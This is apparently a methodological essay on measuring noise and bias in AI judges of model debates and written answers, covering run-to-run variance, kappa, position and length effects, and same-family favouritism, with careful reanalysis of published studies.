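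Yorke has a good way to separate the effect of changing the instructions from the variation between repeated runs. When the instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. Repeated runs of the two setups, with nothing changed, disagreed on about 20% of outcomes, so only 6.7 percentage points could be attributed to the new instructions. Without the repeats, someone could easily have attributed the whole 26.9% to the wording.

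### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between repeats can look better than it is. Imagine a judge that ignores the debate and picks the first speaker at random 90% of the time. Two of its runs will agree on 82% of debates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although neither contains any information about the debaters. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the random judge. Yorke reports a kappa of 0.763 for GPT-4.1's repeated runs, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and judges from other companies was lower, at 0.435 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.549 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

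The same correction applies when evaluators compare a judge with humans. Norman and colleagues report a large gap between raw agreement and kappa for every judge they tested. On MT-Bench the gap averaged 38.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement (0.849) and kappa (0.511) to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three labels (A, B and tie). With $p_o = 0.849$ and $p_e = 1/3$, kappa would be 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 69%. A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Raw agreement leaves out every item that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and judges may do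 badly on ties.

RewardBench doesn't have this complication because one answer in each pair is always correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6%. With chance agreement of 50%, the formula gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. So correcting for chance is worthwhile, but the 38.6-point gap overstates how much of a judge's apparent skill is luck.

### Repeats, reruns or more motions?

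When the goal is a score and not a single verdict, the evaluator has three ways to reduce noise: use more motions, hold more debates on each motion, or have the judge read each transcript more often. Suppose there are $n$ motions, $d$ debates on each and $r$ judgments of each transcript, all by the same judge. The variance of the average verdict is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{motion}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{nd} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{ndr}.$$

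The first component is how much the debater's chance of winning differs from motion to motion, the second is luck in the speeches, and the third is noise in the judge. The speeches are new in each of the $nd$ debates, and the judge's noise is new in each of the $ndr$ judgments, so each component averages out over a different number. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a similar formula for scores from several judges. Their formula has a fourth term, for differences between judges, that doesn't shrink with more scenarios or generations.

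The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited data from the same judge would give. The first column of standard errors below uses invented variance components of 0.04 for motions, 0.03 for reruns and 0.12 for repeats. They add up to 0.19, about the variance of win–loss verdicts for a debater who wins three debates in four. The second column keeps the first two components but lowers the repeat variance to 0.025. The repeat variance of win–loss verdicts is half the rate at which two runs disagree, so 0.025 means that two runs disagree about 5% of the time, which is close to the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ayyagari's test.

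| Design, one debate per motion | Judgments | Standard error, noisy judge | Standard error, steadier judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 motions, judged once | 100 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 100 motions, judged ten times | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 200 motions, judged once | 200 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 200 motions, judged three times | 600 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

With the noisy judge, ten judgments per debate are slightly better than twice as many motions. Whether they are also cheaper depends on what a debate costs compared with a judgment. With the steadier judge, ten judgments per debate barely help, and doubling the motions is clearly better. Even endless repeats on 100 motions can't bring the standard error below 0.026 for either judge, because the variation between motions and speeches remains. (How many debates it takes to detect a bias of a given size is a separate calculation that depends on the test.)

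Debating a new motion is also always at least as useful as rerunning an old one. With the noisy judge, debating 100 motions twice each gives a standard error of 0.034, compared with 0.031 for debating 200 motions once each. Reruns are mainly useful to evaluators who have run out of good motions or want to know how much chance variation there is in the speeches.

In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate. Six would have remained even with a noiseless judge, because the main limit was the number of prompts. Across all the judges and prompt sets, judge noise added at most one such pair.

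Even a very steady judge can change a ranking when two models are nearly tied. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between runs on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, yet its set of top five models differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because the fifth and sixth were nearly tied. In Yorke's experiment, the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 between runs, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled. That was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back to 11th among 28 models in three identical runs.

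When comparing two models on the same questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, usually found more noise in the models' varying answers than in the choice of questions. This seems to contradict Ayyagari's conclusion about the source of the noise because Ayyagari kept every answer fixed and measured only the judge, which excluded that variation. In a debate, the equivalent noise is chance variation in the speeches, and having the judge reread the same transcript does not reduce it.

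Few studies have measured the components of variation in debates themselves. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) generated debates on ten motions three times and measured how much later speeches returned to earlier arguments. The average difference between Chinese and English debates was similar each time (0.060, 0.043 and 0.054), but the differences on individual motions varied substantially between runs. Lai also had a judge score 20 debates a second time and describes the judge as reliable. However, the study measured repetition and quality, not who won.

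The longest exchanges in Zhu and colleagues' data are simulated ten-turn therapy sessions, which five judges scored from 1 to 5. For four of the five models tested, scores varied more between new sessions of the same scenario than between scenarios. This suggests that variation between reruns can matter in long conversations, but the scenarios all tested the same skills, whereas debate motions can differ greatly in which side is easier to argue.

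Llama-2-7b's debates against itself give a rough estimate of the variances in actual verdicts. The same side won twice on 24 of 25 motions. If the remaining motion was a split, two debates on the same motion disagreed 4% of the time, and half of that, 0.02, is the rerun and repeat variance combined. The total variance was about 0.24, so differences between motions account for about 0.22. Repeats would have been almost useless for these debates. Swapping sides would have helped far more, because it cancels the advantage of the easier side. These figures come from one weak model with GPT-4 as the judge, and the proportions may well differ for other debaters.

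An evaluator can measure all three components in a small pilot with the debaters and judge they plan to use. They hold two debates on each of about 30 motions, with the sides unchanged, and have the judge read each transcript twice. If there are no ties, the repeat variance is half the disagreement rate between two readings of the same transcript. The repeat and rerun variances together equal half the disagreement rate between single readings of the two debates on a motion. The motion variance is the total variance, which is the debater's win rate times its loss rate, minus that sum.

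## How can a judge's lean be told apart from an advantage of side, speaking order or length?

A presentation swap leaves the texts unchanged, but changing who speaks first in a debate held in turns also changes what is said. If Y opens instead of X, Y has nothing to answer and X does, so both write different speeches. If the winner changes, the judge may favour a speaking slot, or one debater may have argued better from that slot. A judge who rewards a better rebuttal is judging correctly, even if the format gave the debater who wrote it a better chance to do so.

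Speaking order can strongly affect the outcome of a discussion even without a judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one discuss exam questions over four rounds and choose an answer by majority vote. They looked at questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one of those two answers. The strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. There was no judge, so the 21-point difference came entirely from what the models wrote to each other. Debaters with assigned sides can't be persuaded to switch, so order may affect them less.

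The effect of speaking order can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent, and scored the agents' attitudes rather than verdicts. In the early rounds, all three agents' attitudes were further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether the neutral agent or one of the partisans had opened.

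### Eight versions of one debate

Two debaters, X and Y, can debate one motion in eight combinations, because X can argue yes or no, speak first or second, and appear to the judge as "Debater A" or "Debater B". Only four debates are needed to cover all eight, because the labels can be swapped without new speeches as long as the debaters never mention them.

Suppose X's chance of winning is one half plus four terms. The term $d$ covers everything specific to X, including any favouritism from the judge. X gains $s$ when it argues yes, $f$ when it speaks first and $l$ when its label is A, and loses the same amount in each opposite case. The last two columns show how far X's chance is from one half.

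| Debate | X argues | Who opens | X labelled A | X labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | X | $d+s+f+l$ | $d+s+f-l$ |
| 2 | Yes | Y | $d+s-f+l$ | $d+s-f-l$ |
| 3 | No | Y | $d-s-f+l$ | $d-s-f-l$ |
| 4 | No | X | $d-s+f+l$ | $d-s+f-l$ |

Each effect has its own comparison:

- For the label, compare the two columns within a row. The speeches are identical and the results differ by $2l$.
- For speaking order, compare debates 1 and 4, where X opens, with debates 2 and 3. X argues each side once in both groups, so the sides cancel and $2f$ remains.
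- For the side, compare debates 1 and 2 with debates 3 and 4, which leaves $2s$.
- For the debaters, average all eight results, which leaves $d$.

Moniri and colleagues ran only debates 1 and 3. The average of those two is still $d$, but the difference between them is $2(s+f)$, so more data from the same design can't separate the effect of side from the effect of speaking order.

The advantage of side, $s$, can be separated from the advantage of speaking first, $f$, with only two debates per motion, by holding debates 1 and 3 on half of the motions and debates 2 and 4 on the rest. If the yes side wins 60% of debates when it opens and 52% when it doesn't, then $s+f=0.10$ and $s-f=0.02$, so $s$ is 0.06 and $f$ is 0.04. But the two halves contain different motions, which makes the estimate of $f$ less precise. If the side matters as much as it did in Llama-2-7b's debates against itself, 100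 motions with two debates each would estimate $f$ with a standard error of about 0.05, more than the effect in this example. Holding all four debates on 50 motions takes the same 200 debates and lowers the standard error to about 0.01, provided that speaking first helps about equally on every motion, because the advantage of each motion's easier side cancels out. Using more motions is still better for measuring a debater's score.

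Even the full set gives only the total effect of speaking order, which combines the judge's preference for a slot with the change in the speeches. To separate the two, the debaters have to write simultaneously, as they did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models defended different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't see. In each round, both wrote without seeing the other's new speech, and their prompts never mentioned positions or the opponent's name. Khan and colleagues could therefore swap the debaters' positions in a finished transcript. They had the judge read every debate both ways and averaged the verdicts. Because some answers are easier to defend, they also swapped the debaters' answers and ran new debates.

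Their swap changed the label and the position together, since Debater A always came first in each round. An evaluator can exchange the labels alone to find out which one matters. The swap was necessary for some of the models, which are now old. GPT-4's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had such a strong position bias that it always chose answer A.

### Reversing the order and the labels in full debates

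*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) tested speaking order and labels separately in turn-based debates. Teams of GPT-4o agents argued over whether news items were real or fake, using 100 of each. Five GPT-4o judges each divided seven points between the two sides, and the odd total of 35 made a tie impossible.

When the other side opened, 12 of the 200 verdicts changed, seven on fake items and five on real ones. When the names "Supporter" and "Skeptic" replaced "Affirmative" and "Negative", nine changed. Cao and Zhao could have used a similar relabelling test to check whether the word "positive" helped the side defending the official answer.

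Han and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to both changes, and the results support this. Even if speaking order caused all 12 verdict changes, it decided only 6% of the verdicts. The true figure may be lower, because a new speaking order requires new speeches. The debaters wrote these at temperature 0.7, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the debates had been rerun with the same setup. Han and colleagues did no such reruns for comparison.

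They also don't report which way the verdicts moved, so speaking first may have given a small but consistent advantage or none overall. These debates were about claims that were either true or false, and the truth of the claim probably decided most verdicts regardless of who spoke first. Speaking order could matter more when the motion has no correct answer and the debaters are well matched.

### What a reversal rate can prove

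When the texts stay the same, a high enough reversal rate is itself evidence of position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold by comparing two simple judges.

One judge cares only about content but is noisy. It has a stable preference within each pair of answers, and picks the preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order. The winner changes if the judge picks the preferred answer in one order and the other answer in the other order. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so the reversal rate is

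$$R_{\text{noise}} = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The maximum is at $p=\tfrac{1}{2}$, where the judge's choice is as random as a coin toss. If $p$ varies between pairs, the overall rate is an average of values no greater than one half, so it can't exceed one half either.

The other judge ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability $q$. The answers trade places between the two readings, so the winner changes when the judge picks the same position twice:

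$$R_{\text{position}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The reversal rate is 50% at $q=\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 100% for a judge that always picks the first answer. A rate clearly above 50% therefore can't come from independent noise alone.

Awuni and colleagues applied the test to four judges comparing written answers, not debates. Each judge read 1,164 pairs in both orders. Solving the second formula for $q$ gives the last column.

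| Judge | Reversal rate | $q$, if the judge followed only position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | No solution |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | No solution |

Gemma 2 clearly fails, but Yi 1.5's result is less certain. With 1,164 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 53.4% is only a little more than two standard errors above the threshold. The actual uncertainty is larger because each prompt supplied six pairs. Awuni and colleagues say that reversal rates alone can't show whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were noisy or had a mild position bias.

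The direction of the reversals settles the matter, and their totals make it possible to work it out. A pair with the same winner in both orders adds one pick to each position. Since 55.4% of all pairs reversed, the first position could receive at most

$$\frac{0.446}{2} + 0.554 = 77.7\%$$

of the picks, and only if the judges chose the first answer both times on every reversed pair. The actual share was 77.8%. Ties, about 3% of verdicts, blur the calculation slightly, but nearly all the reversals must have been double picks of the first answer. Noise would have produced double picks of the second answer just as often. So Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were following position too, on something like 40% of pairs. The value of 0.63 for Yi 1.5 is also doubtful, since a judge like that would pick the second answer twice on 14% of pairs, more than these totals allow. More likely, Yi 1.5 decided about half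 of the pairs by content and the other half by position.

Evaluators should therefore record the direction of reversals as well as their number. A reversal rate above 50% is enough to show position bias, but a judge with a much lower rate can still be biased. These four models are from 2024, and some newer judges do much better, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Norman and colleagues' tests.

The 50% limit applies only to presentation swaps. After a side swap, the winning debater can change far more often simply because one side is easier, as may have happened in Llama-2-7b's debates against itself.

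### Why scoring reversals as ties hides preferences

A common remedy is to score a pair as a tie, with half a win for each answer, when swapping the order of the answers reverses the verdict. This stops position from helping either candidate, but it also hides part of any real preference. Suppose a judge follows position on 55 of 100 pairs and decides the other 45 by content, preferring X on 36 of them. X scores 36 wins plus half of 55, or 63.5 out of 100, which suggests a much weaker preference than the 80% of content-based verdicts that went to X. The judge may also have slightly preferred X on many of the other 55 pairs, but position decided those verdicts.

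In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges' extra support for their own model family was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points over the pairs whose verdicts didn't reverse. The higher figure isn't a corrected version of the lower one, because Qwen 2.5 contributes more of the consistent pairs than Gemma 2 does, and those pairs are probably the ones on which the judges' preferences were strongest. Still, when a judge reverses half the time, a small measured lean is weak evidence that its preference is small. Evaluators should publish the reversal rate next to any lean measured this way.

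### Human judges and the first speaker

The largest reported effect of speaking order on verdicts comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues were mainly testing rhetorical tricks, but they also compared accuracy by speaking order. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

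Liu and colleagues balanced speaking order across their four stories but not within them. The side accusing the culprit always opened in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always spoke second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The 63% accuracy when that side opened is therefore the accuracy on the quarterback and necklace stories, and the 41% when it spoke second is the accuracy on the briefcase and trophy stories. This confounds position with story, although Liu and colleagues write that their balanced design lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding.

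The gap could come entirely from some stories being harder than others. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% on the quarterback story, 66% on the necklace, 51% on the trophy and 29% on the briefcase. The reported significance (p < .001) depends on counting the 369 people as independent evidence about speaking order, but the order varied only between four stories. Even if order had no effect, randomly choosing the two stories in which the true side opens would pick the two easiest one time in six.

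Six AI judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also read the four debates without tricks, and only nine of their 24 verdicts went to the first speaker. The opening side evidently didn't have an overwhelming case, which makes it somewhat more plausible that speaking order affected the human verdicts. But Khan and colleagues found little position bias in their human judges, although both sides in those debates wrote at the same time. A first-speaker advantage with human judges is plausible, but Liu and colleagues haven't established it.

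The effect of speaking order could be tested by reusing the same speeches with the other side opening. This would take little or no rewriting, because the debaters wrote from fixed plans and each rebuttal answered the opponent's planned claim rather than the opponent's actual words. Showing each story in both orders would keep differences between stories from affecting the comparison.

### Length

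Longer speeches may win because the judge favors length or because the debater had room for more evidence. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words and found that the debaters' ratings rose with the word count. They attribute this to the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferring longer speeches. That may be right, but the longer speeches also had room for more quotations from the story being debated, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

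In their main experiments, they asked for 100 words per speech and rejected speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150. A limit like this is easy to apply and removes the largest differences, but one debater can still consistently write more than twice as many words as another. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to 100 words, while the other models varied more, so evaluators should also record how many words each debater used.

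More recent evidence for a preference for length is weak. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in judges of written answers. When Liu and colleagues lengthened one side's speeches in some debates, people's verdicts moved 11.1 percentage points towards the longer side, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 22.3. Even a clearer result wouldn't have shown a bias towards length, because the longer side also received an extra reason with its own supporting facts, and a judge should give weight to that.

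Xu and colleagues changed length indirectly by telling some models to be extraverted or introverted. The extraverted models generally wrote longer justifications, but a side lost between three and four points of influence whichever prompt it received. Writing more evidently didn't help, although these were the group discussions without a judge.

Evaluators can also adjust for length afterwards by including the ratio of the two debaters' word counts in a statistical model of the verdicts. When Awuni and colleagues did this, their estimate of family preference barely changed. The adjustment is a useful check, but if stronger debaters write more because they have more to say, it also removes part of their real advantage.

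Padding a finished transcript is a cleaner test. The evaluator lengthens one debater's speeches by restating points already made, leaves the opponent's speeches unchanged, and has the judge read the original and padded versions several times each. The evaluator then repeats the test with the other debater's speeches padded. If the padded side gains more votes than ordinary variation between repeats would explain, the judge is rewarding length. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should check that the padding adds no new argument and clarifies no existing one, since either could justify the extra votes.

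## How is favouritism towards a judge's own model family measured?

A debater can win because it argues well or because the judge favours its model family, and balancing sides, speaking orders and labels does not separate these two causes. Comparing verdicts from judges of several model families on the same texts can, because the debater's skill is then the same for every judge.

Awuni and colleagues measured this favouritism in the same written-answer experiment that revealed their judges' position bias. Four families of freely downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. They used a crossed design, in which a judge from each family compared every pair on every prompt. Each comparison was made in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers, so any favouritism was towards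 another model in its family. A fifth family, Falcon, failed criteria fixed in advance, partly because its judge called a tie 88.5% of the time.

Reversed pairs count as ties, so a candidate scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each pair. A judge's support for a model family is the average score it gives that family's candidate. Each comparison divides one point between two candidates, so every judge's support averages 0.5 across the four families.

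### Why a strong family makes its judge look biased

The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average, an apparent bias of 0.160. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, so it looks neutral.

Same-family lift is the extra support a candidate gets from its own family's judge compared with the other judges. Qwen received 0.620 from its own judge and an average of 0.544 from the others, while Yi received 0.497 and 0.421, so both had a lift of 0.076. Keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge is better than comparing one judge's scores for Qwen and Yi, because the other judges also gave Qwen higher scores and an unbiased judge would also have preferred it.

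| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for the other families | Apparent bias | Support from the other judges | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Llama's lift comes to 0.033 from the rounded averages.)

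The algebra is short. Write judge $j$'s support for candidate $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_j$ is the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ is the candidate's strength in the eyes of the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the interaction, or how far this judge departs from the panel on this candidate. Every judge hands out the same total, so $\mu = 0.5$ and $a_j = 0$. The strengths sum to zero over the candidates. The interactions sum to zero over the candidates for each judge, and over the judges for each candidate.

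Family $f$'s own judge therefore gives it $0.5 + b_f + \gamma_{ff}$, and gives the other three families an average of $0.5 - (b_f + \gamma_{ff})/3$. The apparent bias is the difference:

$$\text{apparent bias} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

The other judges give family $f$ an average of $0.5 + b_f - \gamma_{ff}/3$. Subtracting that from its own judge's support removes the family's strength:

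$$\text{same-family lift} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

Qwen's support averaged 0.563 over all four judges, so $b_f$ is 0.063, and strength accounts for 0.084 of its apparent bias of 0.160. Yi's support averaged 0.440, and its weakness subtracts 0.080 from its apparent bias, which nearly cancels its lift. Across the four families, the correlation with the Bradley-Terry rating was 0.95 for apparent bias and −0.24 for lift.

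If each judge raises its own family's score by $e$ in every comparison that includes that family, and is otherwise neutral, the lift is $\tfrac{4}{3}e$. This is because a family gains $e$ from its own judge and loses an average of $e/3$ from each of the others, since one in three of its comparisons is against that judge's family. On this assumption, a lift of 0.067 means that a judge favours its family by about 0.050 compared with a judge unrelated to either candidate.

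### How solid is the lift of 0.067?

The lift averaged 0.067 across the four families (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). Each family's lift was distinguishable from zero, although Llama's only narrowly. Awuni and colleagues also estimated the lift under 72 combinations of tie rules, prompt sources and judge sizes. Every estimate was positive, but they ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

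One replication matches the original result less closely than the paper suggests. Rerunning the judges without quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, gave 0.066, compared with the original 0.067. But the rerun used the smaller judge from each family, while the original figure came from the larger ones. With quantisation, the smaller judges had given 0.046 on the full set of prompts. The replication supports the direction of the effect, but the near-identical size is probably luck.

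The most worrying check dropped one judge at a time. The overall figure fell to 0.037 without the Qwen judge, but stayed between 0.071 and 0.091 when any other single judge was dropped. The Qwen judge seems to account for nearly half of the effect.

The overall figure is the judges' average support for their own families minus their average support for other families. With all four judges present, each family counts once as "own" and three times as "other", so candidate strength cancels out. Removing the Qwen judge brings candidate strength back into the figure, because Qwen's strong answers then count only as "other", which raises that average and shrinks the difference. The resulting 0.037 matches, to within rounding, the average of the three remaining judges' apparent biases (0.057, 0.056 and −0.004).

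The published averages are enough to redo the comparison with the candidates held fixed. The three remaining judges gave their own families 0.527 on average and each other's families 0.464, a lift of about 0.063. Dropping the Qwen judge hardly changes the result, since the same three families had an average lift of about 0.064 with it included.

### Do better answers explain it?

Three researchers in language processing labelled 400 of the answer pairs without knowing which models had written them. Awuni and colleagues excluded one labeller under rules set beforehand, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. The team then fitted a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of support for a candidate, to the 248 of these pairs that had usable verdicts from all four judges. The coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370 when the model left out the human label and 0.382 when it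 included the label.

The design nearly guaranteed this result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Every judge evaluated every pair, so good answers were no more likely than bad ones to be evaluated by a judge from their own family, and there was almost no confounding for a quality control to remove. The small rise is to be expected, since adding a good predictor to a logistic model tends to move the other coefficients away from zero. The check does not address whether a judge detects real merits in its own family's answers that other judges miss.

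### Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. Text that resembles what the model would have written gets high probabilities. Awuni and colleagues had each judge compute these probabilities for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 (a typical probability of about 50%) for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 (about 25%) for the rest.

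They then added this predictability to a model that already controlled for quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. An earlier measure of how similar the answers were to the judge's own in meaning and general style had predicted nothing, so not every measure of similarity would produce this result.

The 61% figure doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Two models from one developer share training data, and probably also ideas about what a good answer looks like. If the judge rewards an answer for meeting those shared standards, the answer will also tend to be predictable, so predictability will appear to explain favouritism it didn't cause. Predictable text may also be clearer, and the judge may prefer it for that reason. And in a logistic model, adding a variable can change the other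 coefficients even if it explains none of the original effect, so the percentage can't be read as a share of the favouritism.

An experiment could test whether an answer's predictability itself affects a judge's support for it. Researchers would rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable to a given judge, have people confirm that the quality hadn't changed, and see whether the judge's support shifted. Awuni and colleagues call for a test of this kind but did not run one.

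### Newer judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question, including its own, without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

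Win rates would have been misleading here, just as the apparent bias was. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer only 30.2% of the time, yet it placed its answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

However, a judge can't rank an answer above first place, which limits how much favouritism ranks can show. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. The published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that it ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them at 4.7, so it could raise them much further. Sol's bias of 2.94 places is the largest of the eight, but that doesn't show that Opus has a weaker tendency to favour its own answers.

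Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that they cannot separate favour towards a sibling from favour towards oneself, because this average includes both. The two published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let $A$ be a judge's favour towards its own answer and $S$ its favour towards its sibling's, both measured against judges from other families. The family figure gives $(A+S)/2 = 1.27$. The published figure for a judge's own answer is 1.22, but one of the seven comparison judges is the sibling, so $A - S/7 = 1.22$. Together, these equations give about 1.39 for $A$ and 1.16 for $S$. If that is right, an evaluator who bars a debater from judging itself, but lets another model from the same developer judge it, removes very little of the problem.

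Self-preference also persists when the names are hidden. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with its author, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the judges were evidently responding to something in the text.

Their longest texts were eight-turn conversations between a model playing a doctor and a simulated patient. The bias was about half as large in these conversations, at 0.61 places, and did not clearly change with their length. They are closer to debate transcripts than single answers are, but only one speaker was being evaluated and neither was trying to win.

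Other results vary so much that the favouritism measured in one set of judges is a poor guide to another. In *Re-Search* (2026), which used a two-player questioning game, each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, though the Qwen judge still ranked Qwen last. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, found own-family favouritism of only 0.025 points on a five-point scale, mostly from a single Google judge. Its judges were checking text that had been translated and translated back, a task that perhaps depends less on taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human ratings and the average rating from unrelated judges, and found no family effect for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found one for GPT and Claude judges but not for Llama or Mistral.

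### Compared with whom?

The same-family lift is relative to the other judges on the panel. If every judge overrates Qwen by the same amount, the excess raises Qwen's estimated strength, $b_c$, and the lift is unchanged. If the other judges underrate Qwen, the Qwen judge can have a positive lift without favouring its own family.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared pairs of written answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests that people had already voted on. The table gives a judge's average score for each developer's models minus the voters' score, so a positive number means the judge scored those models higher than the voters did.

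| Judge | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |

For each judge, Han and Kim take the figure for its own developer and subtract its average for the other developers, including Mistral and Alibaba. Opus leans towards Anthropic by 0.173 and Flash-Lite towards Google by 0.193, which looks like favouritism. But the same subtraction shows Haiku, an Anthropic model, leaning towards Google by 0.152 and Luna, an OpenAI model, leaning towards Anthropic by about 0.36, and family can't explain either result. Flash-Lite and Haiku simply seem to have similar preferences.

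Comparing judges on the same candidates doesn't make the conclusion reliable. The three Claude judges average +0.023 on Anthropic's models and the other two judges average +0.068, so Anthropic's same-family lift is slightly negative, at about −0.045. Excluding Luna, one of the two comparison judges, changes the lift to +0.133. Luna agreed with the voters barely more than chance would predict and ran with its reasoning turned off. Two comparison judges are too few to show which figure is right.

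All five judges shared a lean against the Mistral and Alibaba models, scoring them between 0.03 and 0.19 lower than the voters did. Without the human votes, most of that gap would have looked like a sign of weaker answers. The voters could be wrong, but the judges' verdicts alone couldn't have revealed the disagreement. For the same reason, a comparison with people measures something different from a same-family lift. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, but that figure may include tastes that all the AI judges share.

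### Measuring it in debates

No published study appears to have used a crossed design on debate transcripts, or to have reanalysed public debate verdicts in this way. Existing debate data are mostly unsuitable for this analysis. Cao and Zhao's judges may not have read the same speeches, and Mazur's panels exclude models from the debaters' families when feasible, so they yield few same-family verdicts for comparison. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge*, an online post about debates on code and logic problems, used debaters and judges from a single family. A commenter pointed out that a judge from the debaters' family might understand them better, or might miss the same errors. The researchers replied that they thought the second more likely and planned to test judges from other families.

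The missing experiment would not be especially large. Four model families make six pairings, and if each pairing debates 50 motions twice, swapping sides the second time, that makes 600 debates. If one judge from each family reads every transcript twice, with the debaters' labels exchanged the second time, the judges give 4,800 verdicts. The side swap is needed even though all the judges read the same speeches. A Qwen judge already inclined to vote yes on a motion will favour Qwen whenever Qwen argues yes, and without the swap this could be mistaken for favouritism towards its own family.

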